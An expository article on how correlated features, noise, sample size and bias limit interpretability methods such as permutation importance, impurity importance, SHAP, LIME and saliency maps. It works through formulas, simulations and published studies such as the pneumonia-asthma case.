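# How noise, correlation, sample size and bias in training data limit what interpretability methods can show

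## How data enter an explanation

Interpretability methods describe how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its predictions. A bank may want to know which facts about a loan applicant raised the model's predicted risk of default. A cancer researcher may want to know which genes matter to a model that predicts how tumours respond to a drug. Depending on the method, the description is a score for each input, a set of if–then rules, a heatmap over an image, or a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some concept. Researchers also call this field explainable AI, and they call a method's output an "explanation".

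A feature is one input variable of a model, such as income, a gene's activity or a pixel. The label is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. The data-generating process is the mechanism, real or simulated, that produces the features and labels. An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction, or to the model's predictions overall.

### From data to conclusion

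An explanation results from several steps. A real-world process generates cases, and somebody records a sample of them. A learning algorithm uses the sample to choose a function f whose predictions come close to the recorded labels. An explanation method evaluates f, often thousands of times on altered inputs, and condenses the results into scores, rules or a picture. A person then concludes from these, for instance, that the model is safe to deploy or that a certain gene should be tested in the laboratory.

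Data enter this chain at two places. Training data determine the model, so a different sample would have led to a different f. Even with the same sample, different algorithms can produce different models. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, used data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a British health database, to build four kinds of model that recognise who has had a heart attack. The four had comparable accuracy, but body mass index ranked last of ten features in importance for two of them and third for another.

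Data also affect an explanation after the model has been trained. To measure how much a feature matters, most methods replace its value, or treat it as unknown, and see how the prediction changes. The replacement values usually come from a set of reference cases called the background data. Using different reference cases can change the feature's importance score for the same person, even when the model stays the same.

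Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, assign a separate error to each of these places. Let m be the best possible predictor of the label, f the model that training produced, and g the property of a predictor that a scientist wants to know. Model error is the distance between g(m) and g(f), and it depends on the training data. Estimation error is the distance between g(f) and the estimate of it from a finite evaluation set. In their example, a neural network predicts mathematics grades in Portuguese schools, and g is how the expected mathematics grade varies with the grade in Portuguese. The confidence band was narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 (out of 20) and wide outside that range, where the dataset has few students. Most of the width came from model error, so running the explanation on more reference cases would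 have helped little, but retraining on more students with extreme grades might have helped. The band also depends on the untestable assumption that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average over training samples.

### The basic methods

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across cases. In the notation of Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such scores, L is a measure of error, Y the label, X the features and X′ the same features with column j shuffled. The importance of feature j is then

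E[L(Y, f(X′))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

If a model misclassifies 10% of cases, and 16% after the income column is shuffled, income has a permutation importance of six percentage points. Because the shuffle is random, analysts repeat it and average the results, without retraining the model. A related procedure, leave-one-covariate-out, deletes the column and retrains the model, which can then rely more on the other features.

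*Impurity importance* applies to decision trees and forests of them. A tree splits cases into groups using one feature at a time, and each split is meant to make the groups purer in their labels. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of cases with label k. If half of 100 cases are defaults, the index is 0.5. If a split on income then produces two groups of 50, one with 40 defaults and the other with 10, each group has an index of 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. A feature's importance is the sum of these reductions over all splits on it, each weighted by the share of cases that reach the split. A forest's importance scores are averages over its trees. When the label is a number, variance replaces the Gini index. The standard calculation reuses the training data, including the labels.

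*Shapley attribution* (SHAP, in its best-known software form) comes from game theory. It reveals a case's features one by one, notes how much each new feature moves the expected prediction, and averages over all possible orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the score of feature i as

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all M! orders of the M features, S is the set revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 10% with nothing known, 18% with income known, 14% with debt known and 30% with both. Income adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its score is 12. Debt adds 4 or 12 and scores 8. The two scores sum to the 20 points that separate this applicant from the starting prediction.

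Computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in hidden features, either independently of the known ones (marginal) or from their distribution given the known ones (conditional). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes the choice of v as often the most consequential one in the procedure. With marginal filling-in, a feature's Shapley score in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. If each extra 10,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by two points, an applicant who earns 60,000 gets an income score of −4 against a background mean of 40,000, and a score of 0 against a background mean of 60,000.

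*LIME* explains one prediction by fitting a simple substitute model around it. It makes many perturbed copies z of the input, records the model's output f(z) for each, and weights each copy by w(z), which shrinks with distance from the original. It then finds the linear function h that minimises Σ w(z)[f(z) − h(z)]², and the coefficients of h are the explanation. For tabular data, the perturbed copies depend on the training set. In *Source code for lime_tabular*, from the explanation package DIANNA, LIME draws numerical features from normal distributions with the training data's means and standard deviations, and draws categories at their training frequencies.

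*Extracted rules* replace the model with statements a person can read. One procedure runs the model on a set of cases and fits a small decision tree to its predictions, treating them as labels. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if income is below 20,000 and debt is above 5,000, predict default". The share of cases on which the tree and the model give the same prediction measures how well the rules approximate the model. Other systems learn rules directly from the recorded labels, so the rules are the model.

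*Gradient-based saliency maps* are heatmaps, mostly for image models. For each pixel j the method computes |∂f/∂xⱼ|, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. Background data play no part here, and training data affect the map only through f. A popular variant, Integrated Gradients, brings a reference back in. It adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the actual input x:

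(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the prediction depends on its being black.

### The model, the data and the world

People may read an importance score to learn what this model uses, what information the data contain about the label, or what causes the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense.

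A feature is irrelevant to the model if changing it while holding the other features fixed never changes f(x). This does not depend on the distribution of the data. A feature is irrelevant in the data if it is statistically independent of the label, either on its own or given the other features. These two criteria can disagree. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ, each flip alone is independent of the label, but the two together determine it. A feature is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it, as an experimenter does, would not change the distribution of the outcome.

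These notions coincide only under special conditions. In a randomised experiment, the randomised feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. If the label is an exact, smooth function of the features, and the other features do not determine the one in question, then that feature adds information about the label exactly when the function depends on it. Ordinary datasets meet neither condition. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two identical features and the model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. The gradient for each feature is ½, which correctly describes the model, but neither feature adds information once the other is known. Similarly, if X affects Y only through M, intervening on X changes Y, but X adds no information about Y once M is known.

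In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, published with the SHAP software, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and whether each renewed a subscription. They trained a tree-based model on eight features and computed Shapley attributions. Advertising spend ranked among the top three features, with a positive effect on predicted renewal. This describes the model correctly, since it did rely on advertising spend. But advertising has a coefficient of exactly zero in the simulation's renewal formula, so a manager who raised the advertising budget because of this result would gain no renewals. The simulation computes advertising spend from monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, plus random variation, so advertising spend adds no information about renewal beyond those two features. The model relied on it because it summarises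 both in one number.

The same chart shows lower predicted renewal for customers with larger discounts, although discounts slightly raise renewal in the simulation. This happens because the simulated salespeople give the big discounts to customers who need the product least, and need is not among the model's inputs. Attributions for the regional economy did track the true causal effect, because the simulation draws that feature independently of everything else that affects renewal.

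Choosing the model that predicts best can give the wrong sign for an effect. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) simulates a drug that lowers blood pressure. A regression on the right set of features recovers this effect. Adding two more features improves the fit but makes the drug appear to raise blood pressure, because one of them is a common effect of hidden causes of both dose and pressure.

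### A two-feature example

The following sections return to one small data-generating process. Two features, X₁ and X₂, each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is ρ. The outcome depends on X₁ alone:

Y = X₁ + ε,

where ε is random noise independent of both features. For a yes/no label, let Y be 1 when X₁ is above zero and 0 otherwise. One can produce X₂ by taking ρX₁ and adding √(1 − ρ²) times an independent standard normal variable. X₁ might be the activity of a gene that drives a tumour's growth, and X₂ that of a second gene whose activity rises and falls with the first.

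Two of the three questions can be answered before a model is trained. Only X₁ causes Y. X₂ alone predicts Y whenever ρ is not zero, and at ρ = 0.9 it accounts for 81% of the variance in Y that comes from X₁, but it adds no information once X₁ is known. The third question, which variables the model uses, depends on training, because f may put weight on X₁, X₂ or both.

### Testing explanations

Researchers who compare explanation methods on real data mostly check faithfulness and stability. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and stable if it stays similar when one resamples the data, retrains the model or reruns the method. Some authors use "stability" more narrowly, to mean that similar cases get similar explanations. An explanation can be both faithful and stable and still mislead, as researchers on a medical project found in the mid-1990s.

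*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A rule-learning system found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk, and logistic regression picked up the same pattern. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. They trained a new model on 9,847 of these patients and found the pattern again. Their model adds up separate terms for single features and pairs of features, so a reader can inspect the asthma term directly instead of relying on an approximation. The finding was therefore faithful and stable. It was also true of the data, in which asthmatic patients died less often because hospitals sent them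 straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made these patients' predicted risk low.

The usual test of faithfulness deletes or scrambles the features with high scores and checks whether the model's performance drops. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that performance also drops when one removes a feature that has no relation to the label and only helps the model cancel noise in another feature. An attribution method that presents such a feature as informative about the label would therefore pass the test. Permutation importance also scrambles features and measures the drop in performance, so checking it by scrambling repeats its assumptions. Expert judgement is not a safe substitute, because experts can reject a correct explanation when the model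 has found a pattern they don't know.

Synthetic data are useful because whoever writes the data-generating process knows which features carry information and which ones cause the outcome. Dillon and colleagues could compute true causal effects by fixing one feature at a chosen value, rerunning their program and averaging the renewals, an experiment that no company could run on its past customers. Partly synthetic data keep more of the real world's structure. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. This preserved the real correlations among genes while making the true causes known, so the researchers could count how many of the 40 each attribution method ranked near the top.

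Tests on simulated data are better at refuting claims about a method than at confirming them. If a method assigns importance to an irrelevant feature in even one simulated dataset, the claim that it never does so is false. A method that succeeds on twenty datasets may still fail on dependencies that nobody simulated, which is why Haufe and colleagues call this partial validation. A simulation also cannot establish that a particular hospital's or bank's data resemble the simulated data.

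Even when the whole data-generating process is known, the correct importance score may depend on what one chooses to measure. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested attribution methods on data much like the two-feature example, with a yes/no label that depends on X₁ alone. In the noise-free case, they set the true importance of X₁ to 1 and that of X₂ to ρ, because they counted a correlated feature as having an indirect influence. Yet the true model in their set-up is a decision tree with a single split, on X₁, so its output never changes with X₂. Someone who wants to know which features that model uses would set the importance of X₂ to 0. At ρ = 0.9, the correct score for X₂ is therefore 0.9 on one benchmark and 0 on the other, and a method that does well on one must do badly on the other.

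## Correlated features and permutation or impurity importance

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases, producing rows in which that value comes from a different case. These mixed rows are still plausible if the features are independent, but if the features are correlated, many of the rows describe cases that could hardly occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score for pregnancy depends partly on what the model predicts for pregnant men.

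Shuffling makes such rows common in the two-feature example. At ρ = 0.9, the difference X₁ − X₂ has a variance of 2(1 − ρ) = 0.2, and the two values lie more than 1.34 apart in only about 3 rows in 1,000. Shuffling X₂ preserves each feature's own distribution but removes the correlation, so the variance of the difference rises to 2 and the gap exceeds 1.34 in about a third of the rows. The training data held almost no rows like these, so the model has to extrapolate beyond the data it learned from. Different learning algorithms extrapolate differently, and the importance score depends on how the chosen algorithm does it.

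### Exact scores for a linear model

A linear model extrapolates by continuing the same straight line, so we can calculate its importance scores exactly. Let f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. We measure error as squared error. Least-squares fitting ensures that the residual e = Y − f(X) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both features.

Shuffling replaces Xⱼ with a value Xⱼ′ from an unrelated case, which changes the residual to e + bⱼ(Xⱼ − Xⱼ′). In the average of its square, the cross term vanishes because e is uncorrelated with both Xⱼ and Xⱼ′. The error therefore rises by

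bⱼ² E[(Xⱼ − Xⱼ′)²] = 2bⱼ²,

since the difference between two independent draws of variance 1 has variance 2. The correlation ρ does not appear.

*Conditional shuffling* takes Xⱼ′ only from cases with the same value of the other feature, Xₖ. When the features are jointly normal, Xⱼ and Xⱼ′ both equal ρXₖ plus independent noise of variance 1 − ρ². The ρXₖ term cancels in Xⱼ − Xⱼ′, so the error rises by 2bⱼ²(1 − ρ²).

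The third option is to drop Xⱼ and refit the model. The best linear guess of Xⱼ from Xₖ is ρXₖ, so the new model gives Xₖ the weight bₖ + ρbⱼ, and its error is higher by bⱼ²(1 − ρ²). This is half the conditional score because refitting replaces the missing feature with a best guess, whereas conditional shuffling replaces it with a second random draw, which adds its own variance.

With b = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the three scores are 2, 0.38 and 0.19. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), the expanded version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, proves the corresponding results for fitted linear models with any number of features.

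When ρ = 1, the two columns are identical. Models with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then make the same prediction for every case in the data, because each pair of weights sums to 1. Their permutation scores are (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (18, 8). Each pair of scores describes its own model correctly, and the third model's predictions would change a lot if someone changed X₁ alone. But a sample with identical columns can't provide evidence for one of these models over the others, so the scores don't show which feature matters for the label, and they may change when someone retrains the model. If ρ were 0.9 instead, a large enough sample would be enough to estimate the weights accurately.

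Correlation can also make permutation scores too small. If a model spreads its weight evenly over ten identical columns, each has a weight of 0.1 and a score of 0.02, whereas a single column with all the weight would score 2. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of organ transplants, cites a similar pattern in gene data on prostate cancer, where importance scores were low because different combinations of genes could give the same prediction.

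### Forests and neural networks

For more flexible models, extrapolation adds another error. Hooker and colleagues trained random forests on 200 cases from a process much like the two-feature example, with Y = X₁ plus noise and ρ = 0.9, except that both features were uniform between 0 and 1. A correct model would ignore X₂. A tree, however, divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average label in each. Almost no cases have a high X₁ and a low X₂, so the rectangle covering that corner takes its average mostly from cases at one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict a high label there and others a low one. The forest's average prediction then changes with X₂, and shuffling X₂ moves many cases into corners like this one, so X₂ receives importance that it would not have in the true function.

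Neural networks extrapolated differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data agreed near the training cases but diverged elsewhere. This variation also raises the error after shuffling.

Hooker and colleagues then simulated 2,000 cases with ten features. Only the first two features were correlated, at 0.9, and each had a coefficient of 1. Forests and neural networks ranked both above three independent features with the same coefficient, and frequently above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order. In a variant, the first two features had coefficients of 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. Larger samples corrected their inflated ranks when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, their average rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000 cases but stayed at 5 or above.

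Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with other software. The correlated pair again got inflated scores with forests, but with neural networks its scores were close to those for independent features. An analyst therefore cannot judge how wrong a score is from correlation alone.

The same researchers found a much larger distortion in the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas and 13 features. Their linear regression, which included products of pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variance in house values on test data. Shuffling ZN, a measure of zoning for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than a constant guess would have. When the researchers kept the shuffled values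 consistent with the other features, the increase fell to 0.72. Their random forest was much less affected. A forest averages training labels, so its predictions stay within the range of those labels, whereas a regression on products of features has no such limit.

### Impurity importance

Correlation affects impurity importance while the trees are growing, not through extrapolation, because no features are shuffled. At each split, the algorithm picks the feature that reduces impurity most at that point, given the splits above it but not the features it has yet to use. In a random forest, it chooses from only a random subset of the features at each split, so that the trees differ.

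In the two-feature example, a first split on X₁ at zero reduces the variance of Y by 2/π, or about 0.64. A first split on X₂ at zero reduces it by ρ² times that amount, or about 0.52 when ρ = 0.9. A tree with both features available splits on X₁ first. A tree whose subset contains only X₂ splits on X₂, which adds 0.52 to that feature's importance and leaves less variance for later splits on X₁ to remove. Averaging over the forest spreads the importance of X₁ across both features.

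Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, observed the effect in a simulation with twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The others were independent, and two of them, X₅ and X₆, had coefficients of −5. When splits had several features to choose from, trees chose X₃ and X₄ for the first split more often than X₅ and X₆, even though X₄ has no effect. This happened because X₄ is correlated with three influential features, which gives it a covariance with the label of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with −5 for X₅. Most of this advantage disappeared further down the trees, because earlier splits had often already used the features correlated with X₄.

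Impurity importance can be highest for features that have no effect on the outcome. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated 1,000 cases from Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, along with three features that were not in the formula. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.8, except X₁ and X₂, whose correlation was 0.5. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three irrelevant features had higher impurity importance than either X₁ or X₂. When the correlation between X₁ and X₂ was also 0.8, X₁ and X₂ ranked highest.

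The reversal comes from each feature's covariance with the label. With the uneven correlations, X₁'s covariance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and each noise feature's is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A noise feature is the better predictor on its own because it correlates more strongly with both signals than they do with each other. With even correlations, the covariances are 1.8 for the signals and 1.6 for the noise features. These covariances are properties of the data-generating process, so a larger sample would not remove the noise features' advantage in the first split.

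Fröhlich and colleagues propose *local sample weighting* as a remedy. Before evaluating a split on a feature, the algorithm gives more weight to cases with unusual combinations of values, so that the feature is roughly independent of the others in the weighted sample. With perfect weights, the covariance of a noise feature with the label would drop from 1.6 to 0, and that of X₁ from 1.5 to 1. However, a few rare cases then carry much of the weight. A tuning parameter sets the smallest effective sample size allowed. In the simulations, raising this minimum improved predictions but made it harder to separate signals from noise. The method trains a new forest, so its scores do not describe an ordinary forest already in use.

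### Conditional shuffling and refitting

Strobl and colleagues explain that ordinary shuffling tests whether Xⱼ is independent of both the label and the other features. The expected score is zero if it is, but a positive score may show only that Xⱼ is correlated with other features. Conditional shuffling tests whether Xⱼ is independent of the label given the other features.

Exact matches on the other features are rare, so Strobl and colleagues shuffle Xⱼ within the cells of a grid. For each tree in the forest, they take the points where the tree splits the features correlated with Xⱼ and extend these cuts across the whole space to form the cells. They then shuffle Xⱼ inside each cell and measure the loss of accuracy on cases the tree did not train on. In their simulation, this reduced the scores of X₃ and X₄, though they remained too high. It also brought X₁ and X₂ almost level with X₅ and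 X₆, whose coefficients are the same size.

Strobl and colleagues count this last result as a success, but it also suggests that the grid was coarse. Once the other three correlated features are known, only 13% of X₁'s variance remains, so exact conditioning, applied to the true linear function, would give X₁ about 13% of X₅'s score. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, grew larger trees, which produce finer grids. They found that conditional scores favoured uncorrelated features over equally influential correlated ones when each split was chosen from three or eight candidate features. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use an adjustable threshold to set how strict the conditioning is, which moves the score between marginal and conditional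 importance, so two analysts who both report "conditional importance" may have measured different things.

*Restricted permutation*, the method that Borgonovo and colleagues applied to the Boston data, works with any model. It first converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values land in the tails. It then predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among cases, and adds them back to the predictions. Finally, it converts the result to the original scale, which keeps every new value within the feature's observed range. If the converted features are jointly normal, the new rows provably follow the same distribution as the real ones. The score measures the information that a feature carries and the others lack. A second version builds the replacement values with "knockoffs", artificial copies that preserve the correlations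 among features. In the Boston data, ZN scored 54 with this version and 0.72 with the first, so the score depends a good deal on how the replacements are generated.

Refitting avoids artificial rows at prediction time but requires training a new model for each feature. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) defines the quantity that refitting estimates as the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses all features, minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor without the given feature. This difference is a property of the population, and it can be large for a feature that a particular model hardly uses.

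Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features and compared ordinary shuffling with a variant of refitting. The variant shuffles a column and trains a new model on the altered data, which keeps the number of features the same. Temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low after retraining. An analyst who selected features by ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

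Retraining on shuffled columns can also make significance tests flag irrelevant features as important too often. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to a simulation, each with a correlation of 0.7 to one of the real features. The noise features add no information about the label beyond what the real features provide, so a test at the 5% level should flag them about 5% of the time. With shuffled replacements, the test flagged them much more often in many settings, because shuffling also destroys their correlation with the real features. With replacements drawn from the correct conditional distribution, the rate stayed near 5%.

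### Groups and accumulated local effects

An analyst can shuffle correlated features together, moving each pair of values as a unit. In the linear model this raises the error by 2(b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂). At ρ = 1 the formula becomes 2(b₁ + b₂)², so the models with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all score 2. The group score is the same for models that cannot be distinguished using the data, and it cannot be calculated from the single-feature scores. It does not show how importance is divided within the group, and if the group is correlated with features outside it, shuffling still produces unrealistic rows. Refitting also works for groups, and Williamson and colleagues include groups in the definition of their measure.

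*Accumulated local effects* avoid large changes to a row. The method divides the range of a feature into intervals with about equal numbers of cases. It moves each case to the lower and then the upper end of its own interval, leaves the other features alone, and records the change in the prediction. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding them up from left to right gives a curve,

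g(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz,

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x. The variance of this curve can serve as an importance score. In the linear model it is bⱼ² whatever the correlation, so it measures how strongly the model responds to the feature.

Averaging can hide interactions, because a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others may have a flat curve. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, therefore add up the changes along separate paths through similar cases and take the variance over all paths. When a model extrapolated well, their rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary shuffling and took far less computing. When it extrapolated badly, their rankings came closer to the known truth than those from shuffling. Local effects still do not remove the ambiguity at ρ = 1, where the model with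 weights (3, −2) gives the two features scores of 9 and 4, and the one with weights (1, 0) gives them 1 and 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from local effects and were less satisfied with them. One gave values and rankings far from their ground truth, which was the conditional score, and its results depended on the choice of intervals. The other gave the correlated pair the same importance as independent features with equal coefficients. Judged against the conditional score, any method that recovers coefficients assigns too much importance to correlated features.

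### A test for extrapolation

Most of these remedies take extra work, so an analyst may first want to know whether ordinary shuffling is good enough. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test for random forests. A forest's prediction for a case depends only on the training cases that share a leaf, or final group, with it. If those training cases are far away in feature space, the forest is extrapolating. The test adds a column of random numbers to the data before training, shuffles each feature in turn, and measures the average distance from the shuffled cases to the training cases in the same leaves. It then checks whether this distance is greater than the distance after shuffling the random column, which is independent of everything else.

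In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75 and six independent ones, the p-values for the correlated pair were 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine of a random angle, which a correlation table would miss because they are uncorrelated, even though they always lie on a circle. At a correlation of 0.25, there was little extrapolation and the p-values were unremarkable.

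The test loses power as the number of features grows, because distances become similar in many dimensions. Foote and Krizanc saw p-values for dependent features rise in simulations with 10 to 250 features. For a prostate-cancer dataset, they first condensed 630 genes into seven components, each a weighted sum of genes. The importance scores therefore apply to components rather than single genes, and three of the seven components still showed signs of extrapolation.

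### Are conditional scores too low?

Zhu and Apley think that conditional scores underestimate the importance of correlated features. As the correlation ρ between two features approaches 1, their conditional scores fall to zero however large their coefficients, and an independent feature with a tiny coefficient can outrank both. For the ten-feature test at ρ = 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the exact conditional score of a feature with a coefficient of 1 drops from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5. Zhu and Apley judge importance by the coefficient because it gives the change in the prediction when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. They consider this change especially relevant if someone may later control the two features separately and so break the correlation.

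Hooker and colleagues call this drop the compensation effect and still recommend conditional or refitted scores. In linear models the drop follows a known formula, so an analyst can undo it by dividing by 1 − ρ², whereas the error from extrapolation depends on the learning algorithm. For some questions, the low score is also the right answer. Strobl and colleagues cite a study of hospitals in which complication rates after surgery were correlated with death rates, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were. Complication rates therefore add little once the severity of illness is known. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to a journal, nevertheless calls high scores for such features "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance.

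The two camps agree on the formulas but disagree about which quantity to call "importance", so the choice should depend on the decision being made. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a blood test needs to know how well a model could predict without it, and can estimate this by refitting the model without the test. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model responds to postcode needs to measure that response, for example with accumulated local effects. The conditional score could be close to zero even if the model relied heavily on postcode, provided the other features predicted postcode well.

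Low conditional scores are also a poor reason to discard several features at once. Two features with weights of 0.5 each and a correlation of 0.99 have conditional scores of about 0.01 each, but shuffling them together raises the error by 1.99.

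## Correlated features and Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution depends on the values used in place of features not yet revealed. If the features are correlated, the choice of these values can determine which feature gets the credit.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

Let S be the set of revealed features, s their values in the case at hand, and H the hidden features. The *marginal* value function is

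v(S) = E[f(s, H)],

where H follows its usual joint distribution in the background data, whatever the revealed values are. The hidden features keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the revealed ones. The *conditional* value function is

v(S) = E[f(s, H) | S = s],

which draws the hidden features only from cases that share the revealed values. Some researchers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". When the features are independent, the two functions are identical.

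In the two-feature example, take the model f(x) = x₁, which is the best possible predictor of the outcome and ignores X₂. With nothing revealed, the expected prediction is 0. With X₁ revealed, or both features, it is x₁. The two versions differ only when X₂ alone is revealed. The marginal expectation is then still 0, but the conditional one is ρx₂, because a high X₂ makes a high X₁ likely. Averaging over the two possible orders gives X₂ a score of

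½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})] = ½[v({2}) − 0] + ½[x₁ − x₁].

The unused feature, X₂, scores 0 in the marginal version and ρx₂/2 in the conditional version. The scores of X₁ and X₂ must add up to x₁, so the marginal attributions are (x₁, 0) and the conditional ones are (x₁ − ρx₂/2, ρx₂/2). For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, X₂ has a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.45. Both scores are calculated from the exact distribution, so a larger sample would not reduce the difference.

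Conditional scores can be large even when the prediction is average. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 0, yet the conditional scores are −0.45 and 0.45. Someone who knew only that x₂ = 1 would expect a prediction of 0.9, but x₁ is lower than they would expect from x₂.

For a linear model f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the same steps give X₁ a conditional attribution of b₁x₁ + ½ρ(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂). If the two columns are identical, so that ρ = 1 and both values equal x, this simplifies to ½(b₁ + b₂)x. The three indistinguishable models with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) therefore all have conditional attributions of (x/2, x/2), while their marginal attributions are (x, 0), (x/2, x/2) and (3x, −2x).

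### Arguments for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional function. Their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, used the marginal function as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal function is the right one to use, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

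They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. A patient's genes may influence one another, but changing the number entered for one gene doesn't change the numbers entered for the others. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the average output when the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution, which is the marginal function. This requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another, only that the program's inputs cause its output.

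Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical binary features and the model f(x) = x₁. The conditional score of the unused feature is 0.25 or −0.25, depending on its value. They consider this a failure, because a feature that the function does not use should score zero.

Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, its marginal Shapley value was zero, but its conditional Shapley value was not, and the conditional values of the other features shrank.

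Chen and colleagues argue that whether this is a fault depends on the use. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Their example of a use that suits marginal values is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one by one, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

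This result was close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, setting feature i to its mean changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly its marginal score. The experiment shows that marginal scores predict the effect of editing one entry in an application form. But an applicant who actually changes one thing, such as their debt, may change other entries too.

Shapley scores of either kind are also an unreliable guide to how far to change a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is the only input and follows a standard normal distribution. A person with x = 1 gets a score of +2 for that feature, which might suggest that a higher x would raise the output further, but the output is already at its maximum.

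### Arguments for conditional values

The main objection to marginal values is that computing them, like computing permutation importance, involves running the model on unrealistic rows that combine values from different cases. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature computed as X₃ = X₁X₂, where drawing X₃ from another case almost always breaks the equation.

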